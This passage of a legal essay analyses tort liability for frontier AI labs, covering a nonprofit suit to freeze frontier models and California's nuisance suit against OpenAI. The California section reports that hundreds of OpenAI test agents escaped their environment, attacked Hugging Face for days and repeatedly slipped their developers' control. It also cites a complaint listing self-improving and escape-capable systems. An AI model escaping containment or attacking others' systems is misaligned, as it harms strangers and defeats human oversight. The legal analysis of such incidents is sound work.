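Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, that labs create risks for other people. Regulators have to know which precautions to require, while liability gives the lab a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Liability works less well when the lab cannot pay or the victims cannot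 prove causation. Proving causation is already a problem for the families suing OpenAI.

Ramakrishnan also examined existing law with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey in a 2024 report for RAND, a policy research organization. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* concludes that labs already face significant exposure, especially if they neglect leading safety practices such as red teaming, but that courts have not settled how existing rules apply. Critics of Weil can use the report to argue that negligence already encourages testing, so courts should see how well it works before adding anything stricter. The report is less useful against Shavell, whose complaint concerns the harm that remains after labs adopt those practices.

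Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to special rules for new technologies. He argues that early legislation tends to protect established companies and discourage experiments, and that the general rules of tort law are adequate for AI, as they were for earlier inventions. This argument is better against a new AI liability statute than against Weil's reading of section 520, because the rule on abnormally dangerous activities is itself one of those general rules, and judges have extended it case by case.

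Yao rejects the assumption that either the user or the company must be wholly responsible for what an AI system does. He also warns that developers facing unpredictable liability may innovate less or move to more favorable jurisdictions. A clear rule of strict liability would remove one source of unpredictability, because a lab would not have to guess how many weeks of testing a jury will demand, but the lab still would not know which deaths jurors will attribute to its model.

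Weil's argument is strongest for systems that act on their own and injure strangers, and weakest for a chatbot that its users chose to open. A family suing over GPT-4o can plead this theory, but will probably need to prove negligence or a product defect to win.

### The nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five AI developers from building more capable models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies.

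The suit directly attacks the labs' level of activity, but it does not ask the court to hold them strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop conduct that violates some other law. The Raines' fifth cause of action relies on the same statute.

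Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a small website, lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Those accusations closely follow the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code, so nuisance law is probably the basis for much of the alleged illegality.

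Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the organization had not spent the money on the lawsuit itself.

A recent case about plastic waste shows that the choice of claim can matter. Environmental groups sued Exxon Mobil for public nuisance and unfair competition, and the case went to Judge Seeborg, who also has the Lyons case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let the nuisance claim continue but dismissed the unfair competition claim, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Public Nuisance Claims Continue to Gain Traction in Plastics Litigation*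 explains. The AI nonprofits have based their suit on the same unfair competition statute. However, a federal trial ruling does not bind a state judge, and the facts are very different.

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each developer from building or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day the nonprofits sued. The other would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control. Neither order would withdraw an existing chatbot or compensate a family.

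An injunction is also much less selective than strict liability. Banning all four of the hypothetical lab's releases would have prevented two harmful ones and two that were worth $79 million after counting the harm. Strict liability would have left the lab free to make the good ones. The nonprofits' best answer is that damages cannot deter a disaster nobody can pay for. They cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That argument does not apply to individual suicides, because a large lab can afford the damages.

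None of the companies had responded in court by November 13, and no judge had ruled. Florida has asked for a narrower limit in its own case, requesting in September that a judge bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that filing. The pause shows that a lab can reduce its activity without a court order, but it doesn't show that the lawsuit was the reason.

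### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI companies in the same court on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. The case is narrower than a headline such as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) might suggest, because it does not treat the whole business as unlawful.

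The suit concerns the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards for the tests, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

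The state mostly accuses OpenAI of failing to take care. It says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state separately accuses OpenAI, under the Unfair Competition Law, of misleading people about its safeguards.

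In California, a nuisance claim can rest on careless conduct, on intentional and unreasonable conduct, or on an abnormally dangerous activity, so the state could win without a judge deciding that AI development is abnormally dangerous. Still, part of the state's reasoning resembles Shavell's. The California Attorney General's Office argues in a press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Strict liability would shift that same cost to the company.

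The case complicates the demand for more testing because testing can itself create risk. An extra week of testing GPT-4o in 2024 would have endangered few outsiders, since testers were mainly looking for bad answers. But a week of testing autonomous agents can put strangers' computers at risk, so the number of tests becomes an activity level of its own. A lab should count that risk as part of the burden in the Hand formula, and a plaintiff who asks for more testing of agents should also explain how the lab could contain the agents.

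Families can expect only limited help from this suit. Any civil penalties will go to the government, and the alleged conduct took place two years after the GPT-4o launch. Section 1101 of California's Evidence Code generally bars a plaintiff from using a company's conduct on one occasion to prove that it behaved the same way on another. A lawyer could still search the state's evidence for documents from 2024 or witnesses who worked on both GPT-4o and the later agents.

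### Pleading both kinds of liability

A family could plead negligence in testing and strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity in the same complaint. In the negligence count, the family should name the specific test that OpenAI failed to run. In the activity count, it should allege that operating the model for the public would have remained highly dangerous even if OpenAI had tested the model with reasonable care.

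The plaintiffs have to describe the activity carefully. "Releasing AI models" is so broad that a judge will probably call it common. "Releasing a chatbot that flatters minors and remembers their secrets" is less common, but it sounds like a complaint about one product's design, which belongs in a product liability claim. "Operating a frontier model for unrestricted public use" is between the two in breadth and focuses on OpenAI's decisions about whether and how widely to offer the model.

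The same evidence can help one count and hurt the other:

| Evidence | Careless testing | The activity |
|---|---|---|
| A missing test would have exposed the fault | Helps prove causation | Suggests that care could have controlled the danger |
| Faults of this kind escape any reasonable test | Suggests that longer testing would not have prevented the death | Helps prove that the danger remains despite care |
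| OpenAI hurried to launch before Google | Helps explain the breach, and may support punitive damages | Matters little, and suggests that users had a substitute |

The family can reconcile the first two rows by arguing in the alternative. If the missing test would have exposed the fault, OpenAI was negligent and its negligence probably contributed to the death. If no reasonable test would have exposed the fault, OpenAI was offering the public a model that reasonable care could not make safe. Jurors who disagreed with the family about the tests could then still find in its favor.

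That works only if the activity count reaches the jury. The judge decides whether an activity is ultrahazardous, so OpenAI can challenge the count by demurrer. After *Gilead*, a trial judge may be reluctant to impose liability on a manufacturer without proof of a defect. If the count fails, the family must go to trial on the other claims, and OpenAI will want to point out that the family once called the danger unavoidable. The family can weaken that argument by writing "even if OpenAI had taken reasonable care" throughout the activity count and never alleging that testing would have been useless.

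Plaintiffs should also keep the evidence that testing was rushed in the case. Strict liability alone does not support punitive damages, so a family that relied only on the strict-liability count would lose its reason to show jurors what Altman knew.

OpenAI faces a similar conflict. It will want to defend against the negligence count by arguing that a few more weeks of testing would have missed a danger that appears only in public use, and against the activity count by arguing that careful testing keeps such dangers under control. A family that pleads both counts can ask the company's expert witness which argument is true.
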